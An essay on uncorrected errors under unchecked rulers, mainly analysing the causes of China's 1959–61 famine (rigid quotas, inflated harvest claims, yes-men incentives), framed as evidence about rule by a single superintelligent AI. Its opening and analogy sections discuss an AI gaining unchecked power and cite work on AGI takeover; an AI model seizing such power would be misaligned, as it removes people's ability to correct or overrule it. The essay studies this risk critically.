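# Uncorrected errors of unchecked rulers, and what they suggest about rule by one superintelligence

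## What is an uncorrected error, and what can a precedent show?

In 1959 China's net grain exports reached their highest level of the 1950s and 1960s. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) estimates that more than four million people in China died of hunger that year. Local officials knew that villagers were starving, but nobody outside the leadership in Beijing could make the leaders stop taking the grain.

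The famine caused by the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise China quickly, lasted until 1961 and killed between sixteen and thirty million people. It is one of several twentieth-century disasters that continued after someone in the system had seen the harm. Soviet farming and water management provide other cases, and the Chernobyl reactor accident of 1986 may be another. These cases matter for AI because a sufficiently capable AI system might one day hold more power than Mao or Stalin did, with even fewer people able to refuse it. Whether the comparison holds depends on why the errors lasted.

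An uncorrected error is a harmful policy that continues after evidence of the harm exists somewhere in the system, whether or not the ruler has seen it. A county official's count of the dead is enough evidence. The definition also includes policies that the ruler is happy with, as long as they harm the people living under them, so some of the cases are not errors in the ordinary sense.

An unchecked authority is a ruler or body whose decisions no court, election, press, rival or subordinate can overturn. Subordinates may still argue, delay or soften an order. Fan and colleagues found that Chinese provincial officials returned some of the collected grain to hungry villages, but these officials could not cancel the deliveries that Beijing demanded. A ruler can also become unchecked over time. In 1956 Zhou Enlai, China's premier, could still argue with Mao about the pace of industrialisation.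 Under pressure from Mao, he publicly confessed in 1958 that his caution had been a mistake.

External feedback is information or pressure about a decision's effects that comes from people the decision-maker does not control. For example, where merchants trade freely, a bad harvest raises the price of grain, whatever a provincial secretary reports. The Chinese government had closed the private grain markets and controlled the newspapers, and local officials staged what leaders saw on tours of the countryside. Nearly everything the leaders learned about the harvest came from people whose careers they controlled.

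### Four steps to a correction

Before a ruler withdraws a harmful policy, four things normally have to happen. Someone detects the harm, someone reports it, the decision-maker accepts the report, and the decision-maker reverses the policy. Suppose that a restaurant owner switches to a cheaper glass cleaner, and the residue makes some of the guests ill. The correction can fail at any point:

1. Detection: the guests feel sick the next day, at home, and blame something else.
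2. Report: a waiter works out the cause, but the last waiter who complained lost his weekend shifts, so this one keeps quiet.
3. Acceptance: the waiter does speak up, and the owner decides that he is lazy and dislikes the extra rinsing.
4. Reversal: the owner believes the waiter, but he chose the cleaner himself and has forty drums of it in the cellar. He keeps using it.

If each of the four steps in this chain works nine times in ten, and the steps are independent, the whole chain works only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). In practice the steps are not independent, because a failure at the end of the chain makes the earlier steps more likely to fail. An owner who punishes one complaint will hear fewer the next month, and after a while the staff will stop looking at the glasses. In 1958, Mao's party removed cautious local leaders, among them Pan Fusheng, who led Henan province. The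 officials who kept their posts could infer that they might be punished too if they reported a cautious harvest figure.

If a restaurant in an ordinary town is badly run, a health inspector can close it or the guests can eat across the road, and neither has to persuade the owner of anything. Checks such as courts, elections and competitors also do more than supply information, because they can overrule or replace the decision-maker. Under an unchecked ruler nobody can do this, so a correction has to wait until the ruler both believes a report of the error and is willing to act on it.

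Uncorrected errors also differ in why the chain broke. An information failure is harm that arises because the decision-maker is mistaken about the facts or doesn't know them. An objective failure is harm that arises because the decision-maker's aims differ from the welfare of those affected, as when the restaurant owner knows about the sick guests but thinks they are tourists who would never have come back. A commitment failure is harm that arises because the decision-maker keeps to a policy that its own aims and information no longer support. The owner with the forty drums is an example, if the sick guests are costing him more than the drums did. Real cases mix the three, and any of them can lead a ruler to reject a report: the ruler may have reason to distrust the messenger, may not care, or may not want to admit a mistake.

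### A world with one decision-maker

The rulers in all of these cases had neighbours, but the ruler of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton would have none. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

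The agency could be a world government or a dictator. It could also be a superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, provided nothing else was powerful enough to threaten it or thwart its plans. Bostrom also counts a single moral code that everyone follows and enforces on everyone else. No singleton exists.

A singleton need not be an unchecked authority. A democratic world republic would be a singleton, but its voters could still remove a bad government. Mao's China was unchecked at home but was one state among many. The relevant comparison with Mao is a singleton that is also unchecked, which would lack outside pressures as well as inside ones. When one state among many adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may overtake it, invade it or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign technology filters in, and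 the sight of better-off neighbours can inspire reform or revolution. Bostrom argues that these protections would not operate in a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies within its borders to reduce the danger. He adds that surveillance and other security technology might make a singleton permanently stable, in which case nothing outside it would ever end an error.

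The same note also gives reasons for favouring a singleton. A single agency could solve coordination problems that a divided world may be unable to solve, including dangerous arms races. Bostrom warns against assuming that a singleton would have the usual vices of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity and lack of imagination; some might and others might not. This warning is important for anyone who reasons from Mao or Stalin, because much of what went wrong under both men went wrong inside such bureaucracies.

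Bostrom thinks Earth-originating intelligent life will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because of the long historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. This is an argument from precedent, and a fairly weak one, because the trend gives little evidence about whether the last step, from some two hundred states to one, would resemble the earlier steps.

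### When a precedent carries over

An argument from precedent is a kind of argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form. The argument starts from a source case that resembles a target case in certain known respects and has some further feature, and it concludes that the target has that feature too, or one like it. Here the source might be China in 1959, the target a superintelligent singleton, and the further feature a harm that continues long after someone has noticed it. At best, such an argument makes its conclusion plausible, which can mean that the conclusion is now more probable or only that it deserves a closer look.

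Having many similarities between two cases is not enough to justify an inference from one to the other. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", among swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines do too. Thomas Reid's 1785 argument for life on other planets is more reasonable but has a related weakness. Reid observed that the planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons, and he thought it not unreasonable that they might also have inhabitants. These similarities were real, but Reid could not tell which of them, if any, had something to do with life. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected the argument because so much that might be relevant was unknown.

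Both arguments lack a causal link between the similarity and the harm. The philosopher Mary Hesse required that the feature to be carried over be causally connected, in the source case, to the similarities already known. There must also be no compelling reason to deny the same kind of connection in the target. Bartha (2009), in *By Parallel Reasoning*, requires something similar, a clearly stated relationship that can be generalised. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, treats analogy as a matter of shared relations, whether or not the things look alike. So a disaster under an unchecked human ruler is evidence about a superintelligent one only if the mechanism that caused the harm is present in both. It is not enough that both hold absolute power or that both promise abundance.

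Hesse's condition is arguably too strict as a general rule. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He guessed correctly, without a mechanism to explain why, that pointed metal would attract lightning too. But he ended his list by calling for an experiment, and nobody can install a superintelligent world ruler as an experiment and then undo it if it turns out badly.

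Toxicologists face a milder version of the same difficulty. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of the philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries*, describes how they dealt with one case. Aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. Testing them on people would be unethical, and general resemblance could not show which animal was the better model for humans, since rats and mice look far more like each other than like people. So researchers compared how each species metabolizes the poison, stage by stage. The first phase was similar in all three. In the second, mice detoxified the poison very effectively, but rats and humans did not. The rat was therefore the better model for humans.

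Steel calls the underlying problem the extrapolator's circle. To know that the source is a good guide, a researcher must already know how the target works, but then the source is unnecessary. Steel avoids the circle by comparing the two only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that matter, using whatever partial evidence about the target is available.

For rulers, the four steps of correction can serve as the stages. Suppose that a famine dragged on because officials who feared for their jobs sent in false reports. The precedent then bears on a superintelligent ruler to the extent that it, too, depends on reports from agents who gain by misreporting. If it can measure the harvest for itself, this particular argument lapses. (That would not show that the ruler was safe, since it could fail in some way that has no historical counterpart.)

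The method probably doesn't work as well for societies as it does for livers, and Trott shares this doubt. Social mechanisms are harder to identify, and an intervention can change the system that produced the evidence. Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott, in which an irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year. At first villagers gained, from the land-poor to the larger landowners. But the second crop left little time to harvest the first, and landowners found that rented combine-harvesters served them better than hired labourers. Wages fell, and wealthy farmers cut back on the feasts and harvest bonuses they had used to secure labour. Handing a government to a superintelligence would be a much larger change than an irrigation project, and what historians have learned about dictators and their ministers might no longer apply.

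A good deal of writing about the dangers of superintelligence skips this work and argues by listing examples. These include Cortés overthrowing the Aztec Empire with a small expedition, the Praetorian Guard auctioning the Roman throne, Soviet factories meeting a quota set in tons by making a few huge nails that were useless, cuckoos laying eggs that pass for their hosts' own, and fishing fleets stripping the North Atlantic of cod. The Great Leap Forward and Chernobyl also appear on such lists.

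A list like this is an answer to readers who think the whole subject is science fiction, because in each entry a capable agent or process really did cause that sort of harm. It also suggests mechanisms to look for. It cannot supply a probability, since the compiler chose cases that ended badly and left out those that didn't, such as the palace guards who stayed loyal. Nor can the entries simply be added together as evidence against rule by a superintelligence, because some involve opposite mechanisms. The cod collapsed because no authority restrained all the fleets at once, which is roughly the kind of problem a singleton could solve, while the Chinese famine came from an authority that nobody could restrain.

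Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, takes a more disciplined approach. He collects reference classes, which are groups of comparable past events whose frequency can serve as a first estimate of a risk. He grants that superhuman general AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". Someone still has to decide which past events are comparable, and that raises the question of mechanism again.

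Easwaran, reviewing Bartha's *By Parallel Reasoning*, observes that people typically turn to analogies in fields they do not yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. Rule by a superintelligence is such a field, and even one well-documented precedent can support two different conclusions about it. Fan and colleagues argue that the Chinese government was largely unaware of the famine through 1959 and 1960. But one could just as easily group the Great Leap with the Vietnam War, as a case of leaders who were warned and continued anyway. If the Chinese government did not know, a better-informed ruler with the same aims might have stopped the grain exports in 1959, but if it knew and continued, better information alone would not have saved anyone.

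## How did a falling harvest become the Great Leap famine?

By the end of 1958 a Chinese village that ran short of grain could get more only from the state. The Communist Party had begun merging family farms into cooperatives in 1952. At first these had 20 to 200 households each, and families could leave. In 1958 the party replaced them with some 24,000 communes of about 5,000 households each and made membership compulsory. The communes stored the harvest in common depots and fed their members in communal kitchens, regardless of how hard they worked. The government banned private stores of grain, ran campaigns against families who hid any, closed the food markets and stopped peasants from moving away.

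Each ban took away one way for a farming family to get through a bad year: eating from its own store, buying grain from a district with a better harvest, or leaving. The state had become the only insurer of food, as Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) put it in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*. *Great Leap into Famine*, Ó Gráda's (2011) review of the historian Frank Dikötter's book *Mao's Great Famine*, points out that the older defences had failed repeatedly before 1949. By one set of estimates, China was also the poorest of the sixty-odd countries with data in every year from 1952 to 1957, so it had little room for mistakes in dividing up its grain.

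Each October and November, after the autumn harvest, the state took part of the grain in compulsory deliveries called grain procurement. The government used this grain to feed the cities, pay for foreign industrial equipment and build up reserves, and the villages ate what was left.

Grain output had risen almost every year since 1949. In 1958 output per head was about the same as the year before, and death rates in 1959 were already above trend. Then production fell by about 15 per cent in 1959. Yet state procurement rose from 46 million tons in 1957 to 52 million in 1958 and 64 million in 1959. Communal kitchens that had served large meals ran out of food early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring. Villagers ate unripe crops from the fields. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960. By then the survivors were weak and had eaten much of the seed, so that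 year's harvest was even smaller. In 1961 the state sent large amounts of grain back to the villages, and by 1962 death rates had returned to trend.

The national death rate roughly doubled, from 12 per thousand in 1958 to 25 in 1960, but the increase varied widely by place. In Anhui province the rate rose from 12 to 69, while in neighbouring Jiangsu it rose from 9 to 18. Kasahara and Li (2019), in *Grain Exports and the Causes of China’s Great Famine, 1959-1961*, collected death records for 1,803 rural counties. The worst-hit tenth of these counties had 52 per cent of the excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected from normal mortality.

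### How many people died

Estimates of the death toll run from 16.5 million, by the demographer Ansley Coale in 1981, to 45 million, by Dikötter in 2010. They vary partly because the evidence came late. Until the early 1980s, according to *Famine in China, 1958–61*, foreign scholars had to rely on press reports, eyewitnesses and scraps of official information. Then the Chinese government released census data, which let demographers estimate the deaths from the ages of the survivors.

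Any count of excess deaths also depends on what counts as normal. China had about 630 million people in 1958, so lowering the assumed normal death rate by just one per thousand adds about 1.9 million excess deaths over three years. Dikötter assumed a normal rate of 10 per thousand. Ó Gráda finds this implausibly low, because the rate just after the revolution was probably about 25, and the party would have had to cut it by more than half in under a decade. (Official statistics for the years before the famine show a rate nearly as low as Dikötter's, perhaps because many deaths went unregistered.)

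Dikötter started from the historian Cao Shuji's estimate of 32.5 million and scaled it up, based on discrepancies between party archives and local gazetteers. He stresses that local officials beat or tortured many people to death, though Ó Gráda regards his figures for these killings as weakly supported guesses. Specialist demographers had put the toll between 18 and 32.5 million, which seems the safer range. These figures exclude the 30 to 33 million births that the famine prevented or delayed.

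### Was there enough food?

Meng and colleagues argue that a smaller harvest and a larger procurement are not enough to explain the famine, because the villages as a whole still had enough to eat. They took the grain output of 19 provinces, subtracted what the state collected (net of what it later sold back), divided the rest by the rural population, and converted it into calories. After the 1959 harvest, this left 2,329 kilocalories per person per day. They estimated that people needed 1,871 for heavy labour and healthy child growth, and 804 to stay alive. Villagers therefore had, on average, almost three times what they needed to avoid mass death. On these figures, millions could starve only if some places had far less food than others.

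The weak point is the figure of 804 kilocalories a day, an average over all ages. It is based on 900 for an adult man, which Meng and colleagues chose partly because volunteers in an American starvation experiment had survived on about that much. A low figure is more defensible for this famine than for most, because public health campaigns had almost wiped out smallpox, plague and cholera, and most victims died of hunger itself. In most earlier famines, disease killed more people than starvation did. Even so, Kasahara and Li reported in *The Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (2017), an early draft of their study, that death rates in Chinese counties rose sharply once average consumption fell below about 1,800 kilocalories a day. The average in their county data during the Great Leap was about 1,770.

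Part of the gap between 804 and 1,800 probably comes from inequality within counties, since a county that averages 1,700 may contain villages with almost nothing. But "almost three times" overstates the margin. Meng and colleagues calculate that the state would have had to take 73 per cent of the 1959 harvest, rather than the reported 24 per cent, to push the rural average below the survival level. With a threshold of 1,800, the same arithmetic gives about 41 per cent. That is still well above the reported figure, so it supports the argument that distribution mattered, though less strongly.

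### More grain, more deaths

More surprisingly, provinces that grew more grain per head had higher death rates during the famine, although the two had no clear relation in ordinary years. The pattern was strong for the harvests of 1958 and 1959 and disappeared with the harvest of 1960, by which time the government had begun to respond.

Falsified figures could produce such a pattern, because the hungriest provinces would look productive on paper if their officials exaggerated harvests the most. So Meng and colleagues estimated the harvests without using output figures from the Great Leap years. They worked out how grain output depended on temperature, rainfall, soil and terrain, land area and rural population from 1949 to 1957 and from 1962 to 1982. These inputs explained 93 per cent of the variation in output. They then used the weather, land and population figures for the famine years to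 estimate what each province had grown.

To avoid relying on official death figures, they also used the 1990 census to count survivors by birth year in 511 rural counties. A severe famine kills small children and prevents births, so it leaves few survivors from the affected birth years. Counties with the best natural conditions for growing grain had the fewest survivors born in the famine years, even among counties in the same province.

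Neither check is perfect. The estimated harvests account for bad weather but not for labour that officials diverted from the fields within a commune, so they may be too high where officials diverted the most. Meng and colleagues tested for this and found that the more productive provinces had, if anything, followed Great Leap policies less zealously. As Kasahara and Li object, survivor numbers partly reflect decisions about having children and miss the deaths of adults and old people.

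### How a quota can starve the better farmland

Meng and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the state set its quotas. Suppose two farming regions have equal populations, and the government intends to leave each 40 units of grain per head. It expects region A to grow 100 units per head and region B 60, so it sets quotas of 60 and 20. Then a bad year cuts both harvests by a fifth.

| Units of grain per head | Region A | Region B |
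|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 100 | 60 |
| Quota | 60 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 80 | 48 |
| Left to eat | 20 | 28 |

If a person needs 22 units to survive, the regions together have enough, since the average is 24. But people starve in A, even though it grew far more than B. Losing a fifth of a large harvest takes away more food than losing a fifth of a small one, and because the quota is fixed, the villagers bear the whole loss.

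In this example, the state could have prevented the deaths without giving up any grain. If it had collected 56 units from A and 24 from B, it would have received the same 80 units, and each region would have kept 24. But it would have had to learn the actual harvests in time and change the quotas.

Meng and colleagues call a system like this inflexible, because the quota does not respond to the actual harvest, and progressive, because it takes a larger share from the more productive region. The Chinese system was both. At the start of the year, the central government set targets for the provinces, which divided them among prefectures, which divided them among counties. Officials based the quotas on verified past output, less an allowance for food and seed. Measuring a harvest accurately often took more than a year, so the quotas rested on harvests from two or more years earlier. About seven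 men on the party's Standing Committee made nearly all procurement decisions, and during the Great Leap Mao cut their meetings from twice a week to six times a year. A 1957 purge of supposed rightists had also sent many government statisticians away for re-education.

Quotas were rigid partly out of ignorance and partly to discourage false reports. Local leaders knew what their villages had grown, and many had under-reported it in the past to keep more grain. If the quota doesn't depend on this year's report, a false report gains them nothing this year, but an honest report of a failed harvest also has little effect. China's leaders knew the danger of high quotas. In 1957 Mao himself warned party members against repeating "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he thought had turned Soviet peasants against their government.

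Meng and colleagues estimate that the quota system explains 32 to 43 per cent of famine deaths, depending on which other influences they allow for. They first reconstructed the harvest that Beijing would have expected in each province by projecting the harvest of two years earlier forward at its recent growth rate. They then compared death rates with the gap between expected and actual harvests from 1954 to 1964. Death rates were roughly flat where the harvest met expectations, and mostly rose as the shortfall grew. With no shortfall anywhere, their model predicts about 10.3 deaths per thousand, close to the average of 10.7 in the three years before the famine. Their estimate comes from comparing this prediction with death rates during the famine.

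Meng and colleagues call this a rough calculation. A government that doesn't know about a failed harvest takes too much grain and is also slow to send any back, and the data cannot separate the deaths due to each. They say their 19 provinces had about 87 per cent of the famine deaths, but the sample leaves out Sichuan, where 13 per cent of the people died according to the Wikipedia article *Great Chinese Famine*. The estimate also relies on comparisons between provinces, which may differ in ways that nobody has measured.

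Ó Gráda himself found that the famine was worst in the poorest regions and where the harvest fell furthest, and that these two factors explain about half of the variation in excess mortality. The quota mechanism fits the link with harvest shortfalls well and the link with poverty less easily, although a poor province can still grow a lot of grain per head.

Meng and colleagues suspect that something similar happened in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, which killed up to 6.5 million people. By a conservative estimate, Ukrainian villages kept enough grain in the worst year for about 1,670 kilocalories per person per day. There too, death rates were higher in more productive regions. Nobody has tested this explanation as carefully as in the Chinese case, but the similarity suggests that the mechanism does not depend on anything peculiar to Mao.

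### The other explanations

Several of the rival explanations are about why the harvest fell. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued in 1990 that the decline began when peasants lost the right to leave their cooperatives. While members could leave, those who shirked risked breaking up the cooperative, but in a compulsory commune they could shirk at their neighbours' expense. Li and Yang (2005), in *The great leap forward*, put more weight on the government's hurry to industrialise. Officials moved labour and other resources from farming to industry and took so much grain that the remaining farm workers were too hungry to work well. Li and Yang attribute 61 per cent of the fall in output to these two policies together.

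The government blamed the weather. Liu Shaoqi, one of China's top leaders, repeated the view of peasants in his native Hunan that the disaster was three parts natural and seven parts man-made. Ó Gráda reports that several weather stations recorded exceptional droughts or floods between 1959 and 1961, though hardly enough to explain why the harvest fell so much more in some regions than in others. Killing sparrows and planting crops too close together may have done some further damage.

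The smaller harvest does not by itself explain who went hungry. In a study published in 2000, Lin and Dennis Tao Yang emphasised that the government gave priority to the cities, where rations seldom fell below subsistence. In Anhui, though, the urban death rate still rose 3.6-fold, while the rural rate rose almost eightfold. The government also increased annual grain exports from 1.9 million tons in 1957 to 4.1 million in 1959 to repay Soviet loans and buy machinery. Net exports from 1958 to 1960 came to about 9.6 million tons, enough to feed at least 16.7 million people for three years.

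Kasahara and Li used one model to compare several of these causes. They estimated how much lower excess deaths in 1960 would have been if one condition in 1959 had been the same as in 1957.

| Condition in 1959 set to its 1957 level | Fall in excess deaths in 1960 |
|---|---|
| Share of the harvest procured | 61% |
| Size of the harvest | 45% |
| Rule for setting procurement | 27% |
| Grain exports | 15% |
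| Weather | 10% |

The figures add up to more than 100 per cent because the causes worked together. In the example above, region A starves because its harvest fell and its quota didn't, so either preventing the fall or lowering the quota would save the same people. *Grain exports and the causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Kasahara and Li, 2020), the published version of the study, concludes that no single factor dominates. The 27 per cent figure covers only the effect of the procurement rule becoming more rigid and more progressive after 1957, whereas the 32 to 43 per cent from Meng and colleagues is the estimated effect of having inflexible quotas at all, so the first figure doesn't directly test the second.

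Kasahara and Li also estimate that total excess deaths would have been 6 per cent lower if the fifth of counties with the least food had been freed from their export obligations and the other counties had made up the difference. Exports did less harm in counties near a railway or with many party members. They think this is because provincial governments could verify a shortage there and adjust what they took.

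The largest figure in the table is for the share of the harvest that the state took. Rigid quotas alone do not explain why that share rose so far, because the state collected 12 million tons more in 1959 than in 1958, from a much smaller harvest. Either the leaders were willing to let villagers go hungry to supply cities and exports, or they believed the harvest was far larger than it was.

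## Why did Beijing believe in harvests that did not exist?

On 8 June 1958 officials of a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat harvest of 2,015 jin per mu, or about 15 tons per hectare. (A jin is half a kilogram and a mu is a fifteenth of a hectare.) China's average for all grain that year was about 1.6 tons per hectare. Communes elsewhere answered with bigger claims, and people called each new record a "sputnik", after the satellite that the Soviet Union had launched the previous autumn. Fan and colleagues list some of the records:

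| Date in 1958 | Province | Crop | Jin per mu | Tons per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Henan | Wheat | 2,015 | 15 |
| 18 June | Hubei | Wheat | 4,353 | 33 |
| 30 June | Hebei | Wheat | 5,103 | 38 |
| 22 September | Qinghai | Wheat | 8,585 | 64 |
| 12 July | Fujian | Rice | 3,275 | 25 |
| 5 September | Guangdong | Rice | 60,437 | 453 |

The Guangdong claim works out at 45 kilograms of rice on every square metre of the field.

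All 22 provinces for which Fan and colleagues found figures overstated their total harvest for 1958, not just the yields of a few show plots. Together they claimed more than twice what they had grown. Jilin, whose strength was heavy industry, overstated its harvest by 13 per cent. Sichuan claimed twice its real harvest. Shandong grew 12.3 million tons and claimed 50 million, an exaggeration of about 308 per cent. Hebei, Anhui, Hubei and Jiangsu each grew between 8.4 and 11.1 million tons, but all four claimed exactly 22.5 million, which looks more like a pledge than a measurement.

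Beijing planned using these figures. At one point Mao and his senior colleagues worried about what to do with so much grain. Mao proposed resting some of the land, and the area sown with grain fell from 134 million hectares in 1957 to 128 million in 1958 and 116 million in 1959. Some 41 million people, about a fifth of the farm workforce, left agriculture between 1957 and 1958. The 1959 harvest was smaller, but the state took more grain from it than it had the year before and raised net exports from 2.7 million tons to 4.16 million. Those exports equalled more than 40 per cent of the grain Beijing moved out of the provinces in 1959.

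Fan and colleagues dispute the common explanation that China exported grain to repay Soviet debts, arguing that the pressure to repay came only after 1961. They add that neither world grain prices nor China's trade balance gave the government a reason to sell so much more in 1959.

The National Bureau of Statistics might have caught the error, but it had no local offices and relied on bureaus that local governments controlled. Its director, Xue Muqiao, wrote in his memoirs that he had advised provincial statisticians to report whatever would please their provincial leaders, but to keep the genuine figures in case Beijing asked for them later. Some provincial offices may well have had the true figures on file while Beijing planned from the false ones.

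A change in the rules made the false numbers more dangerous. From 1955 to 1957 the state worked out a normal yield for each piece of land and fixed the quota for three years. From 1958, according to Fan and colleagues, it based procurement on the harvest expected in the coming year, so an inflated forecast could turn into an inflated demand. (This does not fully agree with the account by Meng and colleagues, in which quotas rested on verified harvests from earlier years.)

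### What the grain shipments reveal

Because nobody can look up what Mao or a provincial secretary believed in 1959, Fan and colleagues tried to infer it from what each level of government did with the grain it controlled. Beijing decided how much each province had to send to other provinces and abroad. Until 1958 it also decided how much of the collected grain each province could sell back to villages short of food, but that year it handed that decision to the provinces. If Beijing knew where people were starving, it should have taken less grain from those provinces, and if provincial officials knew, they should have sold more back to their villages.

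The study covers 28 provinces from 1954 to 1966. Its simplest version measures a province's trouble by how far its harvest fell below its 1955–57 average, using output figures that statisticians corrected after the famine. The table shows how each flow of grain changed for every 100 tons of lost harvest. The estimates allow for population, urbanisation, total procurement and rainfall, for lasting differences between provinces, and for anything that affected the whole country in a given year.

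| Year | Tons sent out of the province | Tons sold back to its villages |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | −28 | +22 |
| 1956 | −29 | +26 |
| 1958 | −3* | +13 |
| 1959 | +4* | +15 |
| 1960 | −4* | +11 |
| 1961 | −12 | +5 |

*Statistically indistinguishable from no response.

In 1954 and 1956, when floods ruined crops in several provinces, Beijing eased its demands on the places that had lost most. Hubei sent 370,000 tons of grain to other regions in 1953 but received 450,000 tons after the flood of 1954. There is no sign that Beijing made similar adjustments in 1959 or 1960, and it resumed them only in 1961. The provinces, by contrast, sold more grain back to hungry villages in every year of the famine, some of it in secret. Li Xiannian, the vice-premier in charge of economic planning, later said that local officials commonly drew on the granaries without telling Beijing.

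Procurement followed the same pattern. From 1954 to 1958, for every 100 tons a province's harvest fell, the state took about 24 to 31 tons less from it. This link disappeared in 1959 and 1960 and had returned by 1961, which makes it less likely that quotas were inherently rigid. Fan and colleagues think they became rigid because Beijing no longer learned about bad harvests.

The results are less clear when severity is measured by deaths instead of lost harvests. Beijing then appears to have taken more grain in 1959 from the provinces where more people were dying, but people may have been dying because Beijing took their grain. The evidence about the provinces also weakens, because their response in 1959 is no longer clearly different from zero when the analysis uses official death rates and accounts for how many party members each province had.

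The May 2016 version of the study is also labelled "preliminary draft", and it gives the rise in procurement in 1959 as 10 per cent in one place and 14.5 per cent in another. The study has probably not passed peer review. The economics index IDEAS lists the work by Fan and colleagues only as a Princeton working paper, and IDEAS's *Wei Xiong*, a page listing the publications of one of the three authors, has no journal article on the famine.

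A deeper difficulty is that the shipments don't show what Beijing believed, since a government that knew about the famine and carried on regardless would have shipped the same grain. Fan and colleagues assume that Beijing would have sent help if it had known. They argue that peasants were the party's base and that Mao knew famines had helped to bring down dynasties, and they point to the flood relief of 1954 and 1956. But a flood was nobody's fault, whereas a famine in 1959 reflected on Mao's own programme, so his response to floods is weak evidence of how he would respond to news of the famine. Zhou (2016), in *Re-examining the History of the Great Famine in China through Documentary Evidence*, concludes from state archives that the Leap's failure was quickly evident and that leaders purposely ignored it. Dikötter likewise argues, in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine*, that Mao received many reports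 and knew about the famine.

The cut in sown land is better evidence than the shipments that Beijing did not know grain was short. A ruler who knew about the shortage but did not care about the villages would still have shipped grain to the cities and abroad, but he would have had no reason to plant less. So Beijing probably believed in the great harvest when it made its plans for 1959. The cut is much weaker evidence of what the leaders believed a year later.

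### Why subordinates agree with their superiors

Fear of a purge explains much of the exaggeration, and Mao also rewarded enthusiasts such as Ke Qingshi, whom he promoted to the Politburo. But Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, describes how the same behaviour can arise in an ordinary firm, where the worst that can happen is a smaller bonus. In this model, the incentives a boss uses to make people work hard also give them a reason to agree with him.

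Suppose a minister wants to know how much grain a district has grown. He has a rough estimate of his own, and he employs a local secretary to make a better one. Counting grain is tedious, so he would like to reward careful counting. But he can't observe how carefully the secretary counts, and nobody will ever learn the true figure. He can only compare the secretary's number with his own and pay more when the two are close.

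This works as long as the secretary doesn't know the minister's estimate. The minister's estimates are scattered around the truth, so counting carefully tends to bring the secretary's number closer to them. But once the secretary can find out the minister's estimate, he can earn the reward by moving his report towards it.

Suppose the secretary's count is 100, the minister expects 140, and the secretary reports the midpoint, 120. A minister who knows the secretary does this can recover the count by doubling the report and subtracting his own estimate. The correction fails only if the secretary has misjudged what the minister expects. If the secretary thinks the minister expects 160, he reports 130, and the minister works back to 120. If the secretary thinks the minister expects 120, he reports 110, and the minister works back to 80. The minister's result is less accurate, but it is no more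 likely to be too high than too low. Fan and colleagues explain that the superior in Prendergast's model likewise makes worse decisions without leaning systematically in one direction.

Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest, and that bosses surrounded by yes-men will probably make more of the decisions themselves. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract, which they call an integrity contract, avoids this trade-off by getting workers both to work hard and to tell the truth. That may be right for firms, but it is of little use to the subordinates of an unchecked authority, because a contract only helps if the boss has to keep to it, and no court could have held Mao to a promise to reward bad news.

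The economist Robin Hanson raises a different objection in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias. In Prendergast's model, a boss should hide his opinion until the last possible moment and, if possible, stop his employees from comparing notes, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions plain. Hanson suggests that they want to display dominance, or that they have bosses of their own, who will think badly of a manager whose staff disagree with him. The second explanation can't apply to Mao, who had no boss, but it fits every official between him and the village. Mao also made his opinion plain. In November 1957 he announced in Moscow that China would overtake Britain in fifteen years, and he spent the following spring attacking colleagues who doubted it.

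Mao added another pressure by encouraging provinces, counties and townships to compete on economic results. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins model a contest in which rewards depend on rank, and find that competition alone can turn employees into yes-men whose decisions agree too closely with preconceived notions. In such a contest, knowing that a neighbour is lying doesn't help an official. If Hubei claims 33 tons per hectare, Hebei will rank below it unless Hebei exaggerates too.

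It is hard to say how much the prospect of promotion mattered, because the best-known attempt to measure it is now in serious doubt. In *The Tragedy of the Nomenklatura*, Kung and Chen (2011) compared provinces led by full members of the party's Central Committee with those led by alternates, who ranked one level below. They argued that alternates had more to gain from promotion, because full membership brought much greater privileges, while full members had little chance of reaching the Politburo. They reported that the excess procurement ratio was about 3 per cent higher in provinces under alternates, a difference associated with roughly 1.1 more excess deaths per thousand people.

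The American Political Science Review, which published the article, has since warned that the core findings are unreliable. Its *Expression of Concern* (2023) cites possible errors in how the article describes its statistical models and compiles its indicators. The original data are unavailable. For details, the editors refer readers to two articles from 2014, including a critique by Dali Yang, Huayu Xu and Ran Tao whose subtitle mentions both career incentives and political loyalty.

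The other, *The Emperor Strikes Back* (Kung 2014), is by one of the original authors and uses a narrower comparison, between leaders who ranked just above and just below the line that separated full members from alternates. Such leaders should have been alike in most other ways. The gap in procurement near the line was three times the average gap between the two groups. This supports the idea that ambition mattered, but China had fewer than thirty provinces, so few of their leaders can have ranked close to the line. The effect may be real, but its size is very uncertain.

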